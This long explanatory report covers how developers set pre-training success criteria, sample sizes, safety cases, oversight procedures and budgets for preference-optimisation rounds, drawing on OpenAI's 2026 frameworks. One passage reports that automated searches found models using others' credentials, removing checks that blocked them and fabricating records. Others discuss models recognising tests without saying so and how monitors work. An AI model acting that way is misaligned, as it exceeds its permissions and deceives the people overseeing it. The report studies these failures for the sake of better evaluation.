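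Apollo's access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

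## How success criteria are written before training

In both of OpenAI's release decisions, outsiders could not tell which test result would have failed the model. To write a usable criterion, a developer decides this before training starts by specifying the behaviour, the situations in which to test it, the measure, the threshold and the confidence required. The developer also sets the limit measures and the budget, names who decides, and fixes what happens after a pass, a fail or an unclear result.

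Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples plans a new run. It handles 500,000 customer conversations a year, and its current assistant settles 65 per cent of them. Replacing that assistant would cost $100,000 and each extra percentage point saves $20,000, so a new one has to settle at least 70 per cent to cover that cost. The full criterion might look like this.

| Part | What the retailer writes down |
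|---|---|
| Behaviour | The assistant settles the customer's problem without handing over to staff and without promising anything that the shop's rules forbid. |
| Test population | Problems drawn at random from the last three months of customer messages and locked away before training. Testers play the customers. The retailer picks a checkpoint using other problems and runs this test on that checkpoint only. |
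| Measure | The share of problems settled, as marked by two employees with the shop's rules in front of them. A third decides if they disagree. |
| Threshold | 70 per cent. |
| Required confidence | 95 per cent. In a first test of 500 problems, the assistant has to settle at least 371. |
| Limit measures | At least 94 per cent of refund questions correct, shown with 95 per cent confidence on 3,300 questions. At most 6 per cent of harmless requests refused and 15 per cent of correct answers withdrawn, on 500 questions each. No customer's address given to anyone else in 3,000 attempts to get one. |
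| Budget | Two rounds of training, at $40,000 each. |
| Person who decides | The head of customer service. The data protection officer can veto a release. The training team presents the results but has no vote. |
| Pass | Release to 5 per cent of customers for two weeks, then to everyone. |
| Fail (fewer than 350 settled, or any limit missed) | Keep the present assistant, and write a new criterion before any more training. |
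| Unclear (350 to 370 settled) | Test 1,000 fresh problems. At least 729 settled is a pass, and anything less is a fail. |

If the assistant's true share is exactly 70 per cent, it has less than a 4 per cent chance of meeting the target. At 75 per cent, it passes 98 per cent of the time. At 72 per cent, where the change would bring a small profit, it passes about a third of the time. The retailer accepts that it will often miss this small profit so that it rarely pays for a useless replacement.

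The wording of the behaviour fixes a fault in the first run, where a customer who left happy with a false promise counted as settled. Using whole conversations also matters, because an assistant may refuse a forbidden refund three times and grant it at the fourth request. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

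Developers can easily forget to write a rule for unclear results. Without one, people argue about what such a result means when the launch date is close and the money is already spent. The testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update were in that position.

### Where the threshold comes from

The retailer based its 70 per cent on the cost of replacing an existing assistant. Comparing a new model with the previous one is convenient because developers can run both on the same test without deciding what a good score is in the abstract. But it can allow gradual decline. If each new assistant may be one point worse than the last on refund questions, accuracy can fall from 96 to 86 per cent over ten releases without breaking the rule. The retailer prevents this with a fixed floor of 94 per cent.

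A developer can also compare models against a fixed reference point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law on advanced AI, does this for chemical and biological threats. One of its risk tiers covers models that give a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so a model can't look harmless just because its predecessor gave nearly as much help.

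The same framework also defines its upper tiers for loss of control partly by comparison with human experts. A tier 2 model does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert, and a tier 3 model is better than the best experts at most complex projects.

For ordinary quality, though, the average human error rate can be too lenient a standard. If 2 of the retailer's 100 employees misunderstand the rule on opened packages, about 2 per cent of the customers who ask about it get a wrong answer, and a colleague may notice. An assistant that misunderstands the rule gives all of those customers a wrong answer, even if its overall accuracy matches the staff's. The retailer should therefore set a minimum accuracy for each type of question as well as for the total.

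When a failure causes serious harm, it makes more sense to base the criterion on how much harm is tolerable. Suppose the retailer could tolerate at most 20 disclosures of a customer's address in a year. Over 500,000 conversations, that is a rate of 0.004 per cent. But suppose the assistant discloses an address only when somebody asks about another person's order, which happens in one conversation in 25. Disclosures could then occur in only 20,000 conversations a year, and the tolerable rate in those is 0.1 per cent. If the retailer is right about where the failures occur, it can test only those conversations, which takes far fewer trials.

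OpenAI's framework also begins with harm, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its rules for accepting a risk require a judgement of the scale and likelihood of harm, with a safety margin, but set no maximum probability for such an incident.

### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

If an assistant fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance that $n$ independent trials all go well is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $p$, the developer needs enough trials that a rate of $p$ would produce a clean result at most 5 per cent of the time:

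$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a rate of 0.1 per cent, $n$ is 2,995. Because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small, the number of trials is roughly $3/p$, which gives the retailer's 3,000 attempts. A rate of 0.004 per cent over all conversations would take 75,000 trials, and a rate of one in a million would take three million.

A test result with no failures is harder to get, and proves less, than people tend to assume. An assistant that discloses an address once in 2,000 attempts fails at half the permitted rate, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 attempts without a failure. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent. A developer who wants a good model to pass reliably must either aim for a rate far below the threshold or allow some failures in a larger test. The same claim requires about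 4,740 attempts if one failure is allowed and about 6,300 if two are.

The developer must choose between these designs beforehand. Otherwise, after a single failure, the developer may be tempted to fix the fault and rerun the same 3,000 trials. The rerun would show that the fix works on a known case but give little evidence about other failures of the same kind. To support the claim, the developer needs to run 3,000 fresh trials on the repaired model.

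The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten attempts at each of 300 scenarios make 3,000 attempts, but if the scenario fully determines whether the assistant fails, the nine repeats of each add no information. Three hundred clean scenarios then support only a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent. If the checkers catch only 80 per cent of disclosures, the retailer also needs more clean attempts, about 3,740 instead of 2,995.

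Running more trials of the same test can't reveal failures in situations it doesn't cover. Suppose the test covers 95 per cent of the ways in which customers ask for someone else's address, and the assistant never fails on those but fails one time in ten on the other 5 per cent. The overall failure rate is then 0.5 per cent, five times the limit.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes two ways to look for failures outside a fixed test. One is to monitor real use, which covers a wider range of tasks, but a rare failure may take a long time to appear and monitors can miss it. The other is to have AI agents search for failures by changing the task, watching the response and trying again. These searches found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress and made up records to replace lost data. Such a search can prove that a failure exists,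 but it gives no failure rate because the agents don't choose their attempts at random. An unsuccessful search therefore can't be entered into the formula above.

OpenAI also found that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Evaluation awareness can therefore make test results too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. If that holds more widely, such tests are better for checking whether a new model improves on the old one than for proving an absolute claim like "below 0.1 per cent".

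### Safety cases

When failures are too rare or too dangerous to test directly, the developer has to argue from several kinds of evidence. A safety case sets out that argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from car manufacturing to healthcare have since adopted them.

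For the retailer, "no disclosures in 3,000 attempts" is evidence, and "the assistant is safe to give access to customer records" is a claim. To connect them with an argument, the retailer would have to explain why the 3,000 attempts resemble what real customers do, why the checkers would have noticed a disclosure and what would limit the damage if one happened. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to a claim without such an argument.

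Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that much of the work on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and update it until the system is retired. They give the example of aviation, where an aircraft is considered safe because of the decisions made throughout its design, and not just because the test planes didn't crash. For preference optimisation, the case should therefore cover who the judges were, what information they had and what the reward favoured. A safety case for the retailer's first assistant would have had to mention that the judges could not see the refund rules.

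They also warn against "paper safety", in which people write a document to justify a decision they have already made. AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has similarly objected that developers would do better to collect evidence than to assemble a case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already involves collecting evidence of risk throughout development. Their argument draws on established practice elsewhere, and it is not yet known whether safety cases written this way would make AI training safer.

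Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because a case has to change with the system and its surroundings. Criteria can still be set before training if the numbers stay fixed for one decision while the argument around them remains open to revision. If new evidence shows that the 3,000 attempts were unrealistic, the retailer should withdraw the pass and write a better test, while acknowledging the old threshold.

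### What OpenAI has written down

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* as guidelines on 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Towards safety cases* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

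A detailed account by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case, which covers alignment training, the isolation of the model and live monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
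3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

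The leaders of a run are also personally accountable for its safety case, which counts towards their performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

The guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested and setting blocking thresholds for this. Such a threshold is unusual because it applies to the quality of the evidence rather than the model's behaviour.

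OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's whole path to release into research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's own staff, and use by outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Later the model has more access and its alignment matters more, so an alignment result that is good enough for one stage might be too weak for the next.

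Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its older policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Under the looser November text, the company's judgements at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

Any developer could copy OpenAI's written practice for unclear results. The company has treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did this with GPT-6 Astra in August, applying stricter monitoring because the model might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification.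 The retailer's version might be "this approval lapses if the assistant gains access to payment details".

Most of the exact numbers in the published documents and press reports concern how fast people and systems must react. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI can stop further model output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

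| Decision | Fixed in writing | Left to judgement or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a run after an alert | 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm | Which alerts point to a critical breach |
| Trust the alignment tests | There should be a blocking threshold for test recognition | The value of the threshold |
| Start or continue a reinforcement learning run | Safety case, dissent, response and individual vetoes | Whether the argument is convincing |
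| Move a model to the next stage | A safety review | Whether the combined protections are sufficient |
| Assign a capability tier | Performance levels set before testing | The levels, and a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence |

Response times are easy to standardise because they mean the same thing for every model. The meaning of a permitted deception rate depends on the test, so a published figure would be of little use without the test itself, but publishing the test would make it easier to train models to pass it. That is a fair reason to leave some numbers unpublished, but it doesn't justify withholding them from an outside assessor before the run.

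### Shared thresholds

Two months after the guidelines, OpenAI proposed that companies adopt common thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 22 November that developers should agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Its chief executive and president followed with a joint post on 30 November. They want the first threshold to depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

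The proposed yardstick is perplexity, used together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower value means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) puts the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main test set at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further large changes in ability at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely continuations, and the later model's to a choice between 2.1.

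A perplexity limit would trigger scrutiny rather than measure success. Pachocki concedes in the essay that reasoning step by step makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could raise a model's abilities a great deal in post-training without changing its perplexity. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the model is honest or stays within its permissions. For preference optimisation, the useful part of the proposal is the requirement to demonstrate monitoring before going further, but that part has no number yet. Pachocki specified neither the first limit nor a date for it, as Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the joint post left enforcement open, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's perplexity values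 because they come from its internal code.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with a policy for keeping the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their policies. Google DeepMind combines automated tests with attempts by specialists to provoke failures, and it reports content safety separately from dangerous capabilities. These policies deal mainly with severe risks, so beyond the procedure they offer little help in deciding when a model has become too flattering or too wordy.

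### Failures that nobody listed

A criterion written before training can only include failures that somebody thought of. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, and a stricter threshold on its existing tests would not have helped. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi raises the same worry about OpenAI's new guidelines, because they ask developers to go through a list of risks.

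A partial remedy is to let people block a run or a release without numerical evidence. Suppose each of three reviewers would spot a serious fault 40 per cent of the time and object to a sound model 10 per cent of the time. If they judge independently and each has a veto, they block 78 per cent of faulty models and 27 per cent of sound ones. A majority vote would block only 35 per cent of faulty models, though it would also block fewer sound ones.

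But the calculation depends on the vetoes being independent. Three senior managers who have read the same safety case and face the same launch date will probably miss the same faults, and in the extreme case their three vetoes give no more protection than one. thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that vetoes are not concentrated at one level of management. The written dissent serves a similar purpose, since whoever writes it must look for what the others overlooked.

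thezvi proposes a broader definition of failure that counts an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. For the retailer, a filter could prevent harm by blocking an address before the customer sees it, but the attempt would still show that training had not removed the behaviour.

### When the criterion becomes the target

A training team that knows the release test has a reason to raise the test score rather than improve the model's behaviour. Even if nobody cheats, a team that tries several versions of the reward and keeps the one that does best on the release test has in effect trained on that test.

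Hidden test sets help with this if the team can't keep reusing them. Each time the team learns that a model has failed, it also learns something about the test, so the hidden problems gradually become development problems. The retailer therefore uses its locked set for only one checkpoint and keeps fresh problems ready in case the result is unclear.

A model may recognise that it is being tested even when the test is hidden. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that this is one of the concerns of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned. A blocking threshold for test recognition addresses this only if the threshold doesn't itself become a training target. Penalising the model for mentioning tests in its written reasoning would lower the measured rate of recognition, but the model might still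 recognise tests without saying so. OpenAI's guidelines prevent one way this could happen by keeping the model's reasoning hidden from automated graders.

Outside evaluators can look for gaps that the developer has no incentive to find. Under OpenAI's November agreements, the evaluation organisation Transluce will examine what is missing from OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

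### Changing the rule once the result is in

A developer who writes a criterion can usually rewrite it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate from version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critics saw this as proof that developers keep voluntary commitments only until doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

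OpenAI similarly reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for this, including that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would judge whether the conditions are met.

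The case for such clauses is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. OpenAI gives the same reason for wanting shared thresholds, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind. A company that drops its pledge can still pause. InfoCom reports that Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents. But when a company decides on a pause only at the time, outsiders have no earlier commitment to hold it to.

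Changing a rule after it is written can improve it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely drafted in 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It tightened several safeguards at the same time, which a ban on changing the rules would have prevented.

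When a developer changes a limit, the most important question is whether it already knew the result. Suppose the new assistant answers 93.5 per cent of refund questions correctly and the retailer then lowers the limit from 94 to 93 per cent. It may have a good reason, such as finding out that its own staff manage only 92 per cent, but it could have checked that before training. If the retailer relaxes whichever limit the assistant fails, the limits can't rule out any result. A log would record the old and new limits, the date, the reason, who approved the change and whether the result was known. The retailer would then report the outcome under both limits, so readers could see that the assistant failed the original one.

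A developer can easily alter a log that it keeps for itself. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a safeguard for models. Before testing, the developer sends an auditor a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Staff must then wait a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, before using the model for other work. The hash ties the tests to one checkpoint, and the fixed wait means that rushing the tests saves no time. Hashing would work equally well for success criteria. A developer could file a hash of its criterion and hidden test set before training and reveal both afterwards, which would keep the test secret during training.

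None of this makes people apply the rules in good faith. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi argues that people determined to game a rule can always do so, and that rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture. Robinson, too, blames OpenAI's culture of moving quickly from one launch to the next. According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra supports that reply, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model whose faults were less obvious.

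A written criterion at least makes bad faith easier to see, if someone outside the company can compare it with the decision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment by outsiders with access similar to an employee's, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. An assessor with such access could report that a company had moved a threshold after seeing the result, but might not be able to stop the run. OpenAI's guidelines, for example, give vetoes to the company's own managers.

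## What another round costs, and the case for bounded or open-ended effort

The retailer's written criterion allowed two rounds of training at $40,000 each. To set a budget like that, a developer has to estimate the full cost of a round, how much improvement it is likely to bring and what else the money could fund.

### The cost of one round

Labels are the easiest item to price, though most published prices come from companies that sell them. Second Talent, one such vendor, lists $0.50 to $5 per preference comparison and 10,000 to 200,000 comparisons per dataset, so the labels alone could cost from $5,000 to $1 million. Digital Divide Data, another vendor, gives a similar range for general topics and warns that legal, medical and financial judgements can cost substantially more. According to Lambert, developers who want the most from human data spend hundreds of thousands or even millions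 of dollars on it.

In *The Economics of Alignment*, the blogger jmamath calculates that preferences from AI judges are 11 to 26 times cheaper than human ones. The calculation is based on two published papers, not actual bills, but even the lower figure would cut the price of a $5 comparison to about 45 cents.

Computing costs vary even more. The extra training that produced Olmo 3.1 took about 113,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $226,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Developers of the most capable models also pay to monitor them during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers. (Inference is the computing a model does to write answers and take actions, not the computing that updates it.) Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and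 pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If inference makes up 60 per cent of a run's compute and the developer monitors all of it, the run needs 12 per cent more compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its compute it monitors, so the effect on its total bill is unknown.

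Monitoring costs can also jump mid-project. In August, OpenAI tightened its rules for GPT-6 Astra, extending monitoring from the model's training and evaluations to all its tool use.

Staff time may cost more than the labels. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the pay of their human researchers at $150 an hour. AI tools add to that cost. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and that the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

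An invented bill for doubling a dataset of 10,000 comparisons shows how the items might add up.

| Item | Quantity | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10,000 new comparisons | $5 each | $50,000 |
| Staff | Three people for four weeks | $150 an hour | $72,000 |
| Evaluation | 5,000 fresh human judgements | $5 each | $25,000 |
| Compute | 3,000 GPU-hours | $2 an hour | $6,000 |
| Total | | | $153,000 |

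Here labels make up only a third of the cost, so a developer who counts nothing else will run too many rounds.

The bill also leaves out the cost of delay. If the retailer's saving of $20,000 a point is spread over a year, holding back an assistant that is ten points better than the current one costs about $17,000 a month. The retailer can avoid this by releasing the best checkpoint that passes its limits while the next round runs, but if no checkpoint passes, it has to wait. OpenAI's delays in August came from its safeguards. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

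Finally, people who work on another round can't work on anything else. The retailer's engineers could have spent those four weeks on a filter that stops customers' addresses from leaving the system.

### What more of the same data buys

Aouad and colleagues' data ceiling gives a rough idea of what extra comparisons are worth. If every comparison is useful on every prompt, $M$ comparisons can raise the average true reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among the starting model's answers. The table shows the cost of each doubling at $5 a comparison.

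| Comparisons | Cost of the doubling | Rise in the ceiling | Cost per 0.01σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 20,000 | $50,000 | 0.153σ | $3,300 |
| 20,000 to 40,000 | $100,000 | 0.148σ | $6,700 |
| 40,000 to 80,000 | $200,000 | 0.144σ | $13,900 |
| 80,000 to 160,000 | $400,000 | 0.140σ | $28,700 |

Each doubling costs twice as much as the last and raises the ceiling by slightly less. If the quality of each version's answers has a standard deviation of about $\sigma$, a gain of 0.15σ means that the new version's answer is better than the old one's about 54 per cent of the time. Customers might not notice the difference, and the developer would need about 1,050 comparisons to detect it reliably.

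The actual gain may be smaller. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, the first doubling adds about 0.11σ, or nothing if the divergence budget is the tighter limit.

The formula also shows when to stop buying. Suppose that raising average quality by one $\sigma$ is worth $V$ dollars and a comparison costs $c$. Differentiating the ceiling shows that one more comparison adds about $\sigma/\big(M\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}\big)$, so it pays for itself only while

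$$\frac{V}{M\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}} > c.$$

With $V$ at $1 million and $c$ at $5, the developer should stop at about 42,000 comparisons, which cost $210,000. If the price falls to $2.50, the stopping point moves to about 82,000 comparisons, which cost $204,000. A lower price justifies buying more labels but hardly changes total spending. Since the ceiling is an optimistic estimate of the gain, a real project would probably stop sooner, unless it can find better comparisons to buy.

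### Spending the money differently

Early evidence on scaling was discouraging. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF turned extra resources into improvement less efficiently than pretraining did. Sampling more answers per prompt helped at first but soon stopped helping. Larger reward models brought modest gains. Larger language models gained less than smaller ones from the same reward model. More data and more varied data improved the reward model.

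Adding more prompts can reduce performance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance dropped noticeably when the researchers raised the amount of newly collected training data from 10 per cent to 20 or 50 per cent. They concluded that good training prompts are scarce. A developer planning a larger round should check the quality of the extra prompts before paying anyone to label answers to them.

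Developers can also shift money between worked examples for supervised fine-tuning and comparisons for preference optimisation. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) tested five divisions of a fixed number of examples, from all worked examples to all comparisons, on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In several cases a well-divided dataset beat a badly divided one two to five times its size. Spending a high share of the budget on comparisons helped more as the budget grew.

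Despite an apparent conflict, these results can be consistent with *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) when returns are falling steeply. That paper reports that a wide range of divisions of the annotation budget comes within 2 to 10 per cent of the best observed performance. By the ceiling formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 50,000 raises the maximum gain by only 8 per cent, so a division that loses 8 per cent of performance may be as wasteful as discarding four-fifths of the data. A developer who already has the data needn't search for the best division, but one about to buy it could save a lot of money by avoiding a poor one.

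*Balancing the Budget* assumes that a comparison costs the same as a worked example. At Second Talent's prices, a comparison costs about five times as much, which would favour a smaller share of comparisons.

Compute can be divided in several ways too. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, split the compute of a GRPO run into three parts:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{learning}} + C_{\text{reward}}.$$

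The compute budget covers writing answers, scoring them and updating the model. In one study, researchers trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems and varied how the budget was divided while keeping the total roughly fixed. For the 3-billion-parameter model, simple rule-based rewards worked best when about 72 per cent of the compute went on updates. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scored each step of the reasoning, the best share was about 44 per cent, partly because the reward model used some of the budget.

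Those shares maximised the training reward. When Wilhelm and Kao measured correct final answers, runs with many updates usually did best, but a separate judge of the reasoning preferred a middle setting. A developer therefore has to choose the target before deciding how to allocate the compute. The exact percentages are less reliable because the study used one model family and few random seeds. Its accuracy scores came from 500 problems, so their standard error is about 2 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst reward types.

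The largest reported savings come from choosing comparisons more carefully. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, had a 9-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small reward models then predicted which answer a judge would prefer in each possible pair, and the researchers obtained a label only for the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether a remark was positive or negative, comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would teach the model almost nothing, but comparing "Positive" with "Neutral" would be useful. The algorithm updated the language model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons.

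This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. At $5 per comparison, the labels would cost less than $100,000 instead of $1 million. The ceiling in the earlier table doesn't apply because the developer no longer picks the pairs blindly.

Part of the saving comes from updating the model so often. With earlier methods, this eventually made performance collapse, but a small change to the training signal prevented that. A large reward model provided all the labels in place of people and also judged the results, so the saving might be smaller with real annotators. The paper also claims a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates far beyond its data.

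A simpler way to choose comparisons is to drop prompts whose answers are all about equally good. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to estimate the probability that one answer in each pair would be preferred to the other, and measured how far these probabilities were from 50 per cent. Two answers whose scores differ by 0.2 points contribute 0.0025 to this measure, and two that differ by 3 points contribute 0.20. Prompts with low values can produce only small updates in DPO.

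Training on the 10 per cent of prompts with the highest values gave a win rate of 37.0 per cent on a standard benchmark. Training on the full dataset peaked at 36.5 per cent, after about 64 per cent of the data. The half-point lead is too small to mean much, but the developer could have got the same result with a tenth of the labels. The method needs only generated answers and an existing reward model, so the developer can use it to select prompts before buying any labels. It could still discard prompts on which the reward model wrongly scores a true answer and a false one as equal.

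### Deciding on the next round

A developer should pay for another round if its expected benefit exceeds its full cost and the money has no better use. The benefit is larger than the average change in quality, because the developer can keep the old model if the new one is worse. If $G$ is the value of the new model compared with the old one, after side effects, and $C$ is the full cost, the test is

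$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(G,0)\big] > C.$$

Suppose the retailer's next round has an even chance of adding five points, worth $100,000, or losing three, a loss of $60,000. The average change is worth $20,000, which is less than the round's $40,000 cost. But if the retailer keeps its current assistant whenever the new one is worse, the expected benefit rises to $50,000 and the round is worth running. If the retailer's tests miss a decline half the time, the expected benefit falls to $35,000 and the round is no longer worth running.

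A pilot can make a doubtful round worthwhile. Take a $40,000 round with a 40 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of $80,000 and a 60 per cent chance of bringing nothing. Its expected benefit is $32,000, so the retailer should not run it. Now suppose that a $5,000 pilot gives a positive result for 80 per cent of good rounds and 20 per cent of useless ones, and the retailer goes ahead only after a positive result. The expected profit is

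$$0.32\times\$40{,}000-0.12\times\$40{,}000-\$5{,}000=\$3{,}000.$$

A developer with 10,000 comparisons can estimate the value of doubling them by training on 5,000, then on all 10,000, and measuring the difference. This difference should be slightly larger than the gain from the next doubling, and measuring it requires no new training labels. The developer would learn almost nothing from a pilot that added 1,000 comparisons of the same kind, because this raises the ceiling by only 0.02σ, and detecting a gain of that size would take more than 50,000 test comparisons.

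A pilot on smaller models can help divide a budget. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation*, good divisions on small models also worked well on large ones. Wilhelm and Kao are more cautious about their small trial grids, which reliably showed whether a run needed a high or a lower share of updates, but the settings chosen this way did not improve results in held-out runs. Such a pilot helps rule out bad plans but can't guarantee that a full round will succeed.

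The developer needs new comparisons to pilot something new, such as judges who can look up the refund rules. A few hundred may be enough if the expected effect is large, for example if the new judges reverse many of the old verdicts.

### Should the work ever end?

The case for bounded effort is that gains shrink from round to round while costs and risks do not. In simulations, most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and in real models, side effects such as sycophancy grew along with the targeted behaviour. Suppose each round has a 10 per cent chance of introducing a fault that the tests miss and that costs $100,000 to fix, an expected harm of $10,000 a round. For a retailer that gains $20,000 from each point of improvement, this hardly matters in a first round that gains ten points, but it cancels half the benefit of a later round that gains one. Setting a limit also forces a developer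 to compare preference optimisation with other work, whereas a permanent training team can nearly always find something to improve.

The case for open-ended effort starts with failures that barely affect an average score. Suppose the retailer has a 2 per cent chance each year of a data leak that would cost $5 million. A round that halves this chance is worth $50,000 a year, more than its $40,000 cost, even if the target score stays flat. New abilities and new users also bring failures that earlier rounds could not have addressed. After its findings about Astra, OpenAI began to apply its main alignment techniques at more stages of training and to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout.

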